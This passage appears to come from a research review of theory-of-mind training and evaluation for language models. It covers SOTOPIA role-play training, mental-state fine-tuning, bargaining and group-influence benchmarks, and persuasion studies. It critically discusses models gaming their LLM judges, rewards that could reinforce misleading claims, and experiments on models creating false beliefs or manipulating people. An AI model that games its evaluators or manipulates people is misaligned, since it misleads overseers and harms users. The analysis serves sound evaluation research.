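| Questions only | 52.3 | 22.7 | 38.6 |
| Both | 57.1 | 65.4 | 37.5 |

Training on dialogues greatly improved the conversational replies and raised the theory-of-mind average by 5.8 points, so some skill carried over from conversation to belief questions. Training on questions raised the average by 11.8 points but did not improve the replies. The two halves of the training data differ in size as well as kind, and neither consisted of false-belief stories, so training on those might have a different effect.

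These results also don't show that access to the user's state caused the gains. None of the main comparisons includes a model that learned from the same assistant when it lacked that access, and any set of attentive, well-written replies might have produced gains too.

### Rated role-play

Most other training of this kind uses *SOTOPIA* (2023), an environment in which two agents play characters with private goals. In one scenario, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, and one wants to share it while the other wants to keep it. A language model then reads the conversation and rates each character on seven dimensions: achieving the goal (scored from 0 to 10), being believable, preserving the relationship, gaining knowledge, keeping secrets, following social rules, and benefiting materially. No dimension measures whether a character correctly worked out what the other one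 believed or wanted.

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral-7B to imitate conversations in which GPT-4 played both characters, and then to imitate its own best conversations. GPT-4 chose the examples by rating goal completion. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning that rewarded individual remarks. GPT-4o read each finished conversation and gave every remark a share of the credit between 0 and 1, which was multiplied by the score for the whole conversation. Each remark's final reward was the average of its results for goals, relationships and knowledge, after they were put on a common scale.

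Both teams also asked people to rate conversations from the hardest scenarios. The studies used different partners and judges, so scores can be compared only within each study.

| Study | Model | Goal score from GPT-4 or GPT-4o | Goal score from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Trained Mistral-7B | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 |
| 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B, rewarded for goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
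| 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B, all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 |

GPT-4 rated the trained Mistral model almost as highly as itself, but human raters scored it nearly a point below GPT-4. The human ratings still rose with training, by 2.05 points for believability and 1.91 for relationships, and the rise in their overall average implies a gain of about 1.35 points on goals. But the gap between automatic and human scores widened during training, as one would expect if the model was partly learning to produce responses that GPT-4 rates highly.

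The 2025 results show the same problem. The new method scored 0.97 points higher than the old one in GPT-4o's ratings, but only about half that in human ratings. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised GPT-4o's ratings by 0.60 points and human ratings by only 0.09. Yu and colleagues argue that their model didn't just learn to match its judge's preferences, because its advantage held with five different automatic judges. But all five are language models and may share preferences that people lack, so the human ratings are better evidence.

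Rewarding relationships alone also produced a goal score of 7.24, slightly higher than the score from rewarding goals alone. Perhaps getting on well with people helps a character achieve its goals, or the judge may give friendly conversations higher scores on every measure.

### Training a model to write down mental states

Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, made mental states part of the training. Their model guesses what both characters are thinking and feeling, then writes a reply based on each guess. The researchers simulated up to four more turns after each reply and kept the guesses and replies that led to the highest goal scores for the two characters together. They then fine-tuned the model on what they had kept. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest scenarios, where relationship scores run from −5 to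 5:

| Version | Goal | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.26 | 0.58 |
| Untrained, prompted to write mental states first | 5.86 | 2.17 |
| Trained on replies only | 5.70 | 1.36 |
| Trained on mental states only | 6.30 | 2.40 |
| Trained on both | 6.32 | 2.33 |

Writing about mental states before replying helps, and a prompt alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in goals and nearly all of the improvement in relationships. These gains don't show whether the trained model understands its partner any better. The selection favors useful guesses, whether or not they are accurate, so a mistaken guess that led to a generous offer would stay in the training data. Hwang and colleagues say they don't try to recover a single true mental state, and their main experiments don't test the guesses for accuracy.

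Human annotators judged 93.3 per cent of the automatic judge's explanations valid, but this is a weaker check than asking people for their own scores, which is how the two earlier studies found their gaps. In the main tests, the same trained model also played both characters. When the trained 7-billion-parameter model was paired with untrained partners of four sizes, its own goal score ranged from 0.01 points below the prompted version's to 0.55 points above it.

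### Guiding a group and dividing money

Other studies test conduct without training a model. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (Liang and Nakamura, January 2026) tests how well a model can change what a group of four people think and feel over five scenes, for example by encouraging someone who is about to give up. The model picks remarks from a list and answers questions about their effects. People scored 76.6 per cent overall, and GPT-4o, the best of the older models tested, scored 48.9 per cent.

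GPT-4o chose the right remark 62 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the mental state, but correctly predicted or explained the effects only 33 to 41 per cent of the time. It could evidently choose a suitable remark without correctly predicting or explaining its effect on the listeners. The right answers come from a script that a language model wrote and people checked for plausibility, so the test measures agreement with that script, not influence over real people. DeepSeek-V2 averaged 4.2 per cent, far below chance with four options, which suggests that it had trouble with the answer format.

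*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prompting models to reason about the other side changes how they bargain. The agents played an ultimatum game over $10, in which a refused offer led to another round, up to five. The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, and measured how far its behaviour was from what they expected of such a person. They expected a greedy proposer, for instance, to ask for at least 70 per cent.

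The researchers conclude that theory-of-mind reasoning brings agents closer to human norms. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, reasoning about the other player brought opening proposals about 16 cents closer to those norms, but using no reasoning at all brought them 14 cents closer. The evidence is stronger for accepted offers, where reasoning about both players gave the best results and no reasoning gave the worst. However, when the researchers re-analysed the data to allow for games that were not independent of one another, most effects of the reasoning method did not hold up, while the effects of telling an agent to be greedy, fair or selfless mostly did.

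A separate analysis, corrected in an October 2026 revision, found that agents nearly always chose strategies that suited their assigned attitude. Greedy agents chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games. Telling agents what to value thus changed their conduct more reliably than telling them to think about the other player's mind.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Knowing what someone believes makes it easier to correct or exploit their misunderstandings. Better theory of mind might therefore make models more manipulative, though persuasion may not depend on it much. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, try to persuade someone to support one of three policies.

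The target starts out preferring another policy and lacks some of the facts. Two particular facts would make the persuader's policy look best, but a target who learned everything would choose a third policy. So the persuader has to find out what the target knows and wants, and then reveal only the right facts. In half the games, the persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences from the start.

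| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 succeeded (%) | People succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that responds only to relevant facts | Hidden | 6 | 29 |
| | Shown | 65 | 22 |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51 | 34 |
| | Shown | 66 | 35 |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43 | 37 |
| | Shown | 94 | 54 |

When o3 had to ask questions first, it did no better than chance against the program. Against people, it was at least as persuasive as the human persuaders, although its leads were small enough to be due to chance in games where the other player's knowledge was hidden. In those games, it asked people with assigned values only about 0.4 questions on average and revealed more than twice as many facts as human persuaders did. A model can evidently persuade people without learning much about them, so one with a low theory-of-mind score may still be influential.

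The 94 per cent figure comes from only 18 games, and Moore and colleagues discarded more than half of the trials in that experiment, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match the values in a survey. If the pattern holds, giving a model information about a person may increase its influence more than improving its ability to infer that information. Persuasion wasn't always bad for the targets. Those with assigned values never chose a worse policy for themselves than the program would have chosen from the same facts, and in 19 per cent of games they chose a better one. However, the game rewarded withholding facts.

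Slater and colleagues found that models were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones, which they call a positive signal for AI safety. The result is only mildly reassuring, because the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested. The experiment also tested only what models can do when told to, so it doesn't show whether they would choose to create false beliefs. The characters were fictional and always obeyed, and the goals came with no motive.

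The claim that fine-tuning for theory of mind makes a model more manipulative is still conjecture. Hwang and colleagues warn about scams and political persuasion, and Yadav and colleagues about financial decisions, but neither team measured these harms. None of the training studies in this section compared how well a model deceives real people before and after training.

Rewarding a model for achieving goals could also reinforce misleading claims, since, as Yu and colleagues point out, such claims can help someone get a better deal. Wang, Yu and colleagues found a little evidence to the contrary. In a scenario where one character wants to injure somebody, the untrained Mistral model expressed an intention to do so in all nine conversations, and the fully trained model did in four.
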